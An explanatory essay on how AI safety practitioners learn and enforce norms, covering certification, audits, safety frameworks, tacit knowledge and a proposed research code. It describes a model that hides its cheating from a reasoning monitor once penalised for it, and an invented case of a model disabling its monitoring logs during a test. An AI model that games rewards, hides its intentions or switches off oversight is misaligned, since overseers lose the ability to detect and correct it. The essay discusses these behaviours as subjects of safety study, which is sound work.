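# Professional Norms, Self-Regulation and Formal Certification in AI Safety Practice

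## What professional norms, self-regulation, certification and auditing are

AI safety practitioners work to find, measure or reduce dangers from AI systems. Some run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Red-teamers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour before somebody else does. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intended. Security staff protect the model from theft and tampering, and policy staff work on the rules for when a company may release it. Many practitioners work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Others work for independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, for universities and non-profit groups, or for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The field is small, with roughly 1,100 people working in it full time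 in 2025, a little over half of them on technical research.

Nobody needs a licence or membership of a professional body to do AI safety work. A doctor whom the regulator strikes off can no longer practise, but an evaluator whom one company dismisses for careless testing can work for any other company willing to hire them.

AI safety practitioners don't need a licence, so other arrangements have to do what licensing does in other fields. Professional norms are shared expectations about competent and honest work, which colleagues uphold mainly by approval and disapproval. Self-regulation means that an industry or profession sets rules for its own members and enforces them. Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a person, organisation or product meets a standard. In an external audit, people outside the company examine a developer's claims, systems or practices against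 stated criteria. Norms and company rules govern most AI safety work today, while certification and external audit are recent and patchy.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A frontier developer plans to release a model next Thursday. In one test, the model has to finish a programming job while a monitoring program logs what it does, and in four of 200 runs the model switches the logging off. The evaluation team spends two days investigating. It traces two of the runs to a faulty permission setting, but the other two appear to be genuine. The team reports a low rate and an unclear cause, and the company releases the model on time with some extra monitoring. The case raises the questions of whether the team did its work well and who gets to judge that.

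### Learning and judging among colleagues

Other evaluators are best placed to answer, and they learned most of what they know about judging such a result on the job. The usual account of this kind of learning comes from Lave and Wenger (1991), who wrote about midwives, tailors, quartermasters, butchers and recovering alcoholics. They used "community of practice" to mean a group of people who learn a kind of work from one another by doing it together. Newcomers enter through what Lave and Wenger called legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because the group accepts the newcomer as someone who belongs, and peripheral because the newcomer starts with small but real tasks and moves toward full participation.

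In AI safety, such a task might be to read two hundred transcripts of test runs and mark the odd ones. The work is dull and mistakes do little harm, but the team uses the result, and the newcomer learns which oddities experienced colleagues think are worth arguing about. Lave and Wenger present their idea as a way of understanding learning rather than a teaching method, and they sharply separate learning from deliberate instruction in the passages reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*. Newcomers can therefore learn bad habits as well as good ones. If a team skips reruns when a deadline is close, a newcomer learns to skip them too, whatever the induction course taught.

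Some of what colleagues learn from each other is tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully put into written instructions. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began from the remark that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. A medical student can learn every symptom from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose until he has practised at the bedside. Polanyi argued that instruction helps but leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by his own effort. The evaluator who looks at the four strange runs and suspects the test set-up before the model is probably drawing on tacit knowledge.

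Under peer norms, the team's colleagues judge it first, followed by the wider field. Their approval matters a good deal because people change jobs within a small circle and their reputations follow them. But colleagues in the same company face the same deadline, and evaluators elsewhere can judge only what the company publishes. If the release documents mention "extra monitoring" but omit the two unexplained runs, outside evaluators can't object to those runs because they don't know about them.

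### What makes an occupation a profession

Doctors and lawyers also learn from colleagues and care what colleagues think of them, but they belong to organised occupations with powers of their own. Sociologists have disagreed for decades about which features of these occupations matter. In *Defining a Profession*, Saks describes how writers in the 1950s and 1960s listed traits such as advanced knowledge, a code of ethics, educational credentials and altruism. He prefers a legal definition in the tradition of Max Weber, under which an occupation becomes a profession when the state backs a register that admits some people and excludes everyone else.

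Saks gives evidence that an occupation's legal standing does not always match its expertise. British medicine won its professional standing in 1858, before asepsis, when a stay in hospital was often fatal. In England, the government earmarked herbalists for statutory regulation but not acupuncturists, whose knowledge Saks rates as equivalent and whose organisation was arguably more rigorous. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick focus instead on control. In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, they write that the members of a profession, rather than customers or employers, decide what the work is, how to do it and whether someone has done it well.

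Together, these accounts give four things to look for: specialised knowledge, control of entry, a code of conduct, and a power to discipline or expel. AI safety work has specialised knowledge, but no agreed core of it. The best evidence comes from AI assurance, a neighbouring and broader field concerned with measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are, including both hiring software and frontier models. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 professionals and experts in that field. They agreed that the work requires technical skill, legal knowledge and an understanding of risk management, but disagreed about how to put these into practice and even about what "audit" means. One practitioner described the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some independence, as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models,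 which would make a syllabus written for one poor preparation for the other.

Nobody controls entry to AI safety practice. Hiring managers and research fellowships turn applicants away, but each decides only about its own places. In the list of professional traits in Brante's *Professions as Science-Based Occupations*, by contrast, examinations, diplomas and titles decide who may enter the occupation at all. Even the voluntary routes are unclear. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found no clear and accessible way into AI auditing.

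A code of conduct is being prepared, at least for AI assurance in Britain. In June 2026 the government announced an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. A professional register would probably be used to show who follows the code. In September 2026, a year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* reported that work on the code and framework was still under way. That month, BCS's deputy president called for the AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*), so BCS itself did not regard the job as done.

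No body can expel an AI safety practitioner from the occupation. A voluntary code alone will not change that, because someone removed from a voluntary register can keep working. Groves and colleagues concluded that any certification scheme will need a way to enforce its rules against malpractice, and two of their interviewees wanted regulators to provide it. The UK government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard straight away. Saks's example of 1858 suggests a reason to hesitate, because a state can close an occupation to outsiders before its members know very much.

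Without these powers, self-regulation in AI is mostly done by companies, whereas in medicine and law members of the profession have traditionally judged one another. A frontier developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that states which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them, and then applies the policy to its own models. By the test of Muzio and colleagues, this is control by employers. In the invented case, the evaluators can advise and protest, but managers decide how the two unexplained runs affect Thursday's plans.

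Control by the occupation has a mixed record too. Muzio and colleagues cite the corporate scandals at Enron and Parmalat, which could only happen because professional advisers went along with them or took part, and the inquiry into child deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary.

### Standards, certificates, accreditation, licences and audits

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a document from two international standards organisations, contains much of the settled vocabulary of formal checking. A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements for a product, a process or a person's competence. An audit gathers information about something and objectively evaluates how far it meets requirements that were set before the audit began.

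Certification goes further by ending in a public statement. Under the ISO/IEC definition, only an independent party can certify; a company that vouches for its own product makes a "declaration". The certifier can repeat its checks at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC cautions that the statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, which buyers may miss.

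Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is itself competent and impartial. In Britain the accreditor is UKAS, the national accreditation service. In 2025 the UK government noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another body, and the certificate's value depends partly on which body issued it.

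Licensing differs from all of these because doing the work without a licence is unlawful, whereas a person or company can usually do without a certificate unless a customer or a law requires one. People confuse these terms, and the public often assumes more checking than takes place. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market.

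Standards, certificates and audits can apply to a person, an organisation or an AI system. Accreditation applies only to organisations that do the checking, and licensing, strictly speaking, applies only to people and organisations.

| | A person | An organisation | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | The UK Cyber Security Council's standard of professional competence | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI work | The European standards body ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI |
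| **Certification** | The AI governance certificate of the International Association of Privacy Professionals | A certificate that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside body's certificate for certain high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act |
| **Accreditation** | Does not apply | UKAS's pilot for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Does not apply |
| **Licensing** | A dentist's registration | A nuclear plant operator's licence | Nearest equivalent: approval before sale, as for a medicine |
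| **Audit** | A regulator's check of a health worker's training record | A check of whether a developer followed its own safety framework | A bias audit of hiring software in New York City |

Suppose the lead evaluator in the invented case holds a certificate in AI auditing. An examiner judged, perhaps two years earlier, that this person knew enough to practise. The examiner never sees the four runs, and a written examination could test only the skills that can be shown on paper. The certifier might withdraw the certificate after a complaint, but the employer would decide how much that mattered. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cover the company's procedures rather than the evaluator. Its certifier would check how the company manages risk and whether staff have a way to raise a late finding. Neither certifier judges whether two runs out of 200 should have delayed a release.

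### First, second and third parties

The value of a check depends on who carries it out and who pays for it. Checks are usually labelled first-, second- or third-party assessments, but people in AI use these labels in two inconsistent ways.

ISO/IEC classifies assessors by their interest in what they assess. The first party is the person or organisation that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. The second party has a user's interest in it, such as a buyer or consumer group. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant whom a company hires and controls still counts as first-party, and ISO/IEC warns readers not to confuse these labels with the parties to a contract. Groves and colleagues, by contrast, classify outside assessors by whether they have a contract with the company, calling those who do second-party and those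 who don't third-party. They concede that the line is blurred in practice and that "independent audit" sometimes refers to both.

| Who tests the model | Who pays | ISO/IEC label | Label in Groves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own evaluation team | Developer | First-party | First-party |
| A consultant whom the developer hires and controls | Developer | First-party | Second-party |
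| An outside firm under contract, free to reach its own findings | Developer | Third-party | Second-party |
| An outside group with no contract | A charity | Third-party | Third-party |

Audits by outside firms under contract are common but hard to classify. Their work can count as fully independent under ISO/IEC's definition, but a firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

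Insiders have the advantage of knowing how the model was made and where it is likely to be weak. But they also "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as the AI evaluator Rumman Chowdhury put it in a talk summarised by Princeton CITP. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, gives outsiders a supporting role in which they can confirm a company's evaluations or add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when it is appropriate. An article in Tech Policy Press reported that philanthropy had filled part of the funding gap, but called this money unpredictable and insufficient. It proposed that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Such a fund would make an assessor less dependent on any single client, though the industry would still be paying.

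An external auditor in the invented case would start from the criteria. If the company's safety framework requires a rerun whenever a model tampers with its monitoring, the auditor can ask for the records and see whether the rerun took place. If the framework does not cover this, the auditor has no standard to judge the team by, however poor the team's judgement was. New York's bias audits have the same limit. The city's law prescribes one measure, the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. An interviewee in *Going pro?* objected that this measure does not account for whether the software is accurate.

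The auditor would also need the transcripts, and companies are often reluctant to share such material. The UK government lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons. The team found its result a week before release, so unless the auditor already had access and a contractual right to be heard before Thursday, the auditor would be judging the team's work after the model's release.

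## How safety norms spread among AI safety practitioners

No law or professional body required the evaluation team in the hypothetical case to report two runs that it could not explain. If the evaluators felt obliged to report them, they had learned that expectation from other people in the field, perhaps from a mentor or from a forum thread in which someone criticized a careless test. Each of these routes reaches only some practitioners.

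### Forums, careers advice, money and jobs

Much of the field's debate takes place on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in careful reasoning, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers who post results there get detailed criticism far sooner than they would from a journal. People who follow the threads for a few months learn which objections the regular contributors take seriously, such as that the test setup alone may have produced the result.

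Outsiders, such as an experienced tester of aircraft software, can read the discussion but can't easily join it. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, researchers must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Some senior academics don't want to join. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, warned LessWrong's users that established researchers wrote them off because of overconfident claims on the site.

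Careers advice passes on a sense of what work is worth doing. 80,000 Hours is a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The service favours problems that are important, tractable and neglected. In an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*), the researcher Shazeda Ahmed recalled that its job board sent readers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government.

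People concerned about AI safety now openly disagree about whether to take jobs at frontier developers. In October 2026 the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in which he admitted to years of "motivated reasoning" about the risks. A month later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole movement had grown too close to the companies. Neither side has much to offer people worried about biased hiring software. Ahmed pointed out that researchers had studied such problems for years before any community called itself "AI safety".

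Fellowships such as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) teach more directly, by giving early-career researchers a mentor who can tell them that a result looks too good or that a comparison is missing. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so most people who want this training go without it. Personal connections help when places are scarce. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just vetted applicants for a new team, said that choosing somebody he already knew was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger.

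Funders pass on norms through the grant application, because applicants learn which risks to name and what evidence to offer. The most important funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the research group FAR.AI, the political philosopher Rob Reich (2025) asked whether his hosts had Open Philanthropy money and guessed that they did: "It's a good bet whenever one shows up." US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so a project that doesn't interest this circle of donors has few other sources of funding. Applicants can also learn the donors' vocabulary without sharing their beliefs, and a funder who reads only the application may not notice.

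The same money helped place people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. People then move between these organizations. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, and then joined the US government's AI safety institute.

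People who change jobs bring unwritten habits with them, such as how many reruns they consider enough or when they would delay a release over a strange log. Confidentiality agreements stop them from bringing much else. The employers who gain are mostly those already in the same professional network and those that can pay well. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so a university group will rarely hire an experienced evaluator away from a company.

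Preprints, papers posted before peer review, are the most open of these channels because anybody can download one and copy its methods. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in any other field. But a preprint contains only what its author's employer allowed to be published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed drafts closely, that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Students who learn from preprints what a normal result looks like therefore probably see fewer awkward results than the companies' own staff do.

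### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's epistemic culture

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examined several of these channels together. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The research began in 2022 with a look at 80,000 Hours and the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that soon went bankrupt. The team then studied four "sites", which Princeton CITP lists as online community-building (through careers advice and forums), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the method as ethnography, the close observation of a group's ordinary practices.

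Norms also spread through forecasts and prizes, though less obviously than through forums. A forecast that very capable AI is two years away changes what counts as a reasonable way to work. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that people who believe such a forecast may feel they "can't be standing around writing" papers. Prizes pay outsiders to work on questions the community has already chosen, with its members as judges.

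Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community". Its recruiting and research reinforce each other, and its ideas keep circulating because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Navaie also reads the study as showing that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk all coming to think alike. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed said typical recruits had degrees in computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, though some were philosophers. They had read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. She found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists. Some of those interviews may belong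 to a companion project on how alignment researchers work.

The study explains well how a shared outlook forms. It can't settle whether that outlook is mistaken, since physicists also read the same textbooks and hire one another's students. The team went to the places where this community gathers, so it would have met few of the security engineers and civil servants who do safety work without ever visiting a forum. There are likely more of them now than in 2022.

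### Is the field too closed?

Transformer described the AI safety field in similar terms but criticised it, arguing that by building its own system of training, funding and publishing, the field escaped academia's delays but also gave up some of its checks. Funders, researchers and company staff often share offices and friends in a few parts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in mainstream machine-learning venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

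The article has better evidence of bias than friendships, which show only that bias is possible. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do, kept reinventing existing methods. A reviewer from the older field could have prevented this wasted work. A group of critics compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They warned that a small set of overlapping authors, all worried about rogue AI, may read too much into signs of scheming.

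The Transformer article acknowledges that academia has similar problems. Academics also befriend, marry and hire one another, and peer review in computer science is working poorly, with some overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. AI safety insiders, by contrast, can check each other's work in an afternoon. The article's criticism of these insiders carries some extra weight because Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee felt able to criticise the circle that funds it.

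The public is even further removed from safety practice. A later Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, faulted the technical community for sounding the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. Some advocates now pay online video makers to reach a wider audience. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Viewers may come away worried about AI, but they are unlikely to learn how to judge an evaluation.

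Some people inside the field have nearly the opposite complaint, that newcomers absorb too little of its thinking. They describe students who are sure that AI is dangerous but can't reconstruct the argument or state the best objection to it. They also describe experienced people from industry and government who bring valuable skills but hear longtime members discuss ideas nobody has explained to them. These critics say that sharing an office doesn't fix this, and that newcomers and veterans have to teach each other. Veterans would explain their stranger beliefs and take questions, while a former official might explain how a ministry would really handle the veterans' proposal.

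Both complaints can be true of the same programme, which can select people who already agree with its founders and then never make them defend what they believe. The second failure may matter more for safety norms. In the invented case, a newcomer who has learned only to report the rate of strange runs will write "2 per cent" and nothing else. One who understands why the rate is reported will add that a permission setting explains two of the four runs and that nobody can explain the other two.

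### How publishing a safety framework became normal

Companies also learn from each other's documents, and the safety framework is the clearest example. In September 2023 the evaluation group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, described the idea of a responsible scaling policy, an early form of safety framework. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

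Governments then brought in more companies. At the AI summit in Seoul, a few days after Google DeepMind's publication, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, up from one company eighteen months earlier. METR also compared the frameworks' common elements, which made it easier for other companies to draft their own.

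The frameworks use different names for similar parts. Most list a few capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, set thresholds for them, and describe the company's planned tests and safeguards. A company writing its first framework can copy this layout in a week, but it still needs the judgement to set thresholds and staff who can run the tests. Copying also carries over the early drafters' choice of risks, so most frameworks contain little about the harm that biased or unreliable software does to people today.

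The term "red-teaming" has spread further than any shared practice. Reich, who worked at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, complained that "every company makes up a bunch of stuff", calls it red-teaming and puts it on a website. He regards AI as an immature discipline with far weaker professional norms than law or biomedical research. The number of published frameworks is also weak evidence of shared practice. It shows that twelve companies accept the duty to publish, but very little about whether they test to the same depth.

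Reich also thinks that law and professional norms depend on each other. A legislature can demand watermarks on AI-generated content, he says, but the demand is "functionally inert" unless experts have worked out what a good watermark is. By contrast, when the European Union and California took up safety frameworks in 2025, they could require large developers to have them because several had already written their own and begun to revise them.

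### The norm against penalising written reasoning

Another norm concerns training, where outsiders can see much less. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can read it for signs of cheating. The norm is not to penalise the model for these signs during training, because the penalty would reward it both for cheating less and for writing about cheating less.

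OpenAI gave an early version of the norm in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model and said that it did not train the model's written reasoning to comply with its policies. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence for the norm in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave this kind of training a memorable name, "the most forbidden technique".

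In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety and asked developers to measure whether their training was damaging it. The idea had spread across the field in about four months through a preprint, a blog and this joint paper by competitors, without any regulator's involvement.

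A company could also break the norm by accident. Suppose engineers penalize a model for taking shortcuts, but a software bug applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Shortcuts that the model discusses openly would become rarer, which would look like success, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that the model might keep taking others without mentioning them. Staff therefore need a technical check of what each penalty applies to.

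People outside the company would have little chance of finding such an error because they rarely see how a developer sets up its training. For the same reason, they can't easily tell how widely developers follow this norm, and they mostly have to rely on what companies say.

### Navaie's code of research norms

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University would rather have such norms written down, and proposed a code in July 2026. It starts from the difference between an ordinary AI paper, which shows that a system can do something, usually on average, and a safety paper, which has to support the claim that a system will not do something, even rarely and even when somebody is trying to provoke it. A success rate of 99.9 per cent may therefore leave out the cases that matter for safety.

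Under the code's eight principles, researchers should disclose their methods and materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, keep claims in proportion to the evidence, get independent verification, look after their data and code, red-team their own claims, record what they don't know, and state which decisions a result can support. The requirements increase with the stakes. An exploratory idea needs little more than a clear label, while a claim that a company uses to justify deployment has to meet all eight principles.

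In the invented case, the claim that the model rarely tampers with its monitoring would fall in the most demanding class. The team would have to report the two unexplained runs, list the possible causes it had not ruled out, and let an outside group try to refute the claim. Navaie would allow the team to release a redacted version, delay release, or give access only to vetted outsiders, if a named committee with at least one outside member records the reasons and sets a date or condition for reviewing them.

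Navaie aims at "auditability rather than certification". Certifying that a general-purpose model is safe would require bounding how often it fails across every input and situation it might meet, and no finite set of tests covers those. Auditability requires only that an independent reader can reconstruct how the researchers reached a claim, challenge it, and see it updated when new evidence comes in. The claim may still be wrong, but its errors are easier to find. Navaie also suggests that an independent body could certify laboratories that follow the code. Such a certificate, much like one for ISO/IEC 42001, would cover how people work, though a careless buyer could think it covered the model.

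A laboratory that adopts the code by itself has to pay for documentation and outside verification that its competitors do without, and it releases later than they do. It may also look worse, because it publishes failures that others keep quiet. Each laboratory might therefore decline to go first, even if it would prefer that all of them followed the code.

Navaie proposes changing the incentives. Conferences and journals could make the checks a condition of acceptance, as medical journals do with reporting rules for clinical trials. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, and regulators and public buyers could ask for the same evidence. These measures would work best on researchers who want publications or grants. A frontier developer that needs neither can ignore the conferences, journals and funders. Small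 groups would need help with the cost, or the code would favour richer ones.

There is little evidence so far on how badly the field needs such a code. One person, Navaie, checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers out of ten | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8 to 68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
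| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0 to 27.8% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6 to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |

Strikingly, none of the ten papers in the pilot cites an independent check. The interval reported with this result comes from Wilson's standard formula, which for zero cases in *n* papers gives an upper limit of 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or 27.8 per cent when *n* is ten. The pilot is therefore compatible with a field in which one paper in five cites an independent check. A random sample of ten papers from such a field would include none that do about one time in nine.

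The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the single coder made no mistakes, so Navaie goes too far in writing that its upper limit rules out the practice being common even if the coding missed some cases. The coding would also miss replications done after a paper appeared, because the coder looked for independent checks that the paper itself cites. The pilot makes it plausible that researchers rarely get outside verification before they publish, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anybody checks the work later.

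A separate trial tested whether people can apply the scoring rubric, which gives each principle 0, 1 or 2. Navaie and a second coder both scored three of eight well-known papers and agreed on about 20 of the 24 scores. Their weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.79. This is good agreement, but the overlap was so small that a few different scores would change the figure noticeably. The result gives journals some evidence that two people can interpret the rubric in much the same way.

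Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers in the trial, but the group averages range from 0 to 1, partly because a paper can earn a 1 for strong internal checks alone. Only two principles, full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty, scored zero throughout. The eight papers are a poor guide to what researchers do now, because Navaie picked them as illustrations and the newest dates from 2023.

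A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. If it also finds no independent verification, the upper limit will fall to about 11 per cent, and there will be much stronger evidence that the practice is rare. Separately, Navaie proposes to study whether papers that score well are more reliable, first by comparing matched papers and then by running a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory willing to adopt the code.

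## Skills and judgement that are hard to write down

Navaie's code assumes that researchers can write down enough for an outsider to retrace their work. Sociologists who studied physicists trying to repeat one another's work found that written accounts were often not enough, even when nobody was hiding anything. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because small differences in how they set up a test can greatly change the result.

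### Copying a laser

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and nobody could dispute whether a copy worked. Collins interviewed the builders in depth and later traced their knowledge back to five laboratories in North America.

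Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows a lead running from a capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but it doesn't show that the lead has to be short. Somebody working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode.

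Instructions can also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

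Secrecy accounts for some of the trouble. The British universities saw each other as rivals, and one scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". The study therefore can't fully separate what people were unable to write down from what they chose not to share. Collins also chose a new experimental technique because it would show the problem clearly, so older methods may be easier to convey in writing. But even when a journal printed scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, the American group that wanted to follow them phoned the authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

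### Repeating a measurement

Collins later followed a case in which the people with the skill were willing to share it. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for a very long time. Physicists measure this with a quality factor, *Q*. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of the vibration shrinks by a factor of e^(−π*ft*/*Q*) after *t* seconds. The group reported values of *Q* up to 4 × 10⁸. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a vibration with that *Q* takes about 53 minutes to fall to 37 per cent of its original size. Before 1999, nobody outside Moscow had exceeded about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes at the same frequency.

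Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a Glasgow group finally matched the result. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow physicists tried twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks but got no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. Chekhov then checked his notebooks and told them the piece was not as good as he had said.

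In a more contested field, that admission might have led scientists to reject the claim, but the Glasgow group carried on because its members had watched Chekhov work and trusted him. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a *Q* above 10⁸. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what they had learned was physical. The crystal hung from a fine thread that needed a little grease, and the experimenters judged the amount by eye. Chekhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose. But the group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. The Glasgow physicists used to accept a low figure if several runs in a morning repeated it, whereas Chekhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed it. He had good reason, because most mistakes in this experiment let energy leak away and so lower the reading, while few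 can make a crystal ring for longer than it should.

Collins sorts the knowledge that passes between people in this way into five kinds. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples from AI evaluation.

| Kind of knowledge | In the physics laboratories | What it might look like in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Concealed:** the holder keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | Laser builders answered questions but volunteered nothing | A company leaves its most effective prompts out of its release documents |
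| **Mismatched salience:** each side pays attention to different details | Chekhov used much shorter threads than the Glasgow group | A developer doesn't think to mention a memory setting, and the tester doesn't think to ask |
| **Ostensive:** people can show it but can't describe it well | The right amount of grease | How a suspicious transcript differs from a merely odd one |
| **Unrecognised:** neither side knows that a habit matters | Laser builders long ignored a property of the transformer that turned out to be crucial | A tester restarts the machine between runs, which happens to clear leftover files |
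| **Uncognisable:** people can't explain how they do it at all | Speaking a shared scientific language | Sensing that a model's answer is evasive |

A determined group can sometimes work out for itself a skill that another group cannot pass on in writing. In July 1999 an Australian team briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Moscow result, using tungsten wire.

### Building a bomb from a description

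Reinvention is also the main theme of a study in *Knowing Machines*, in which MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi ask whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. The knowledge would last as long as the documents if they held everything a designer needed, but if designers depended on tacit knowledge, it might be lost after a couple of generations without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories, and compared other countries' programmes.

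The basic physics of the atomic bomb was already well understood when Los Alamos opened in 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had been practical engineering problems.

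By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet still described their work as partly an art. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put the necessary judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

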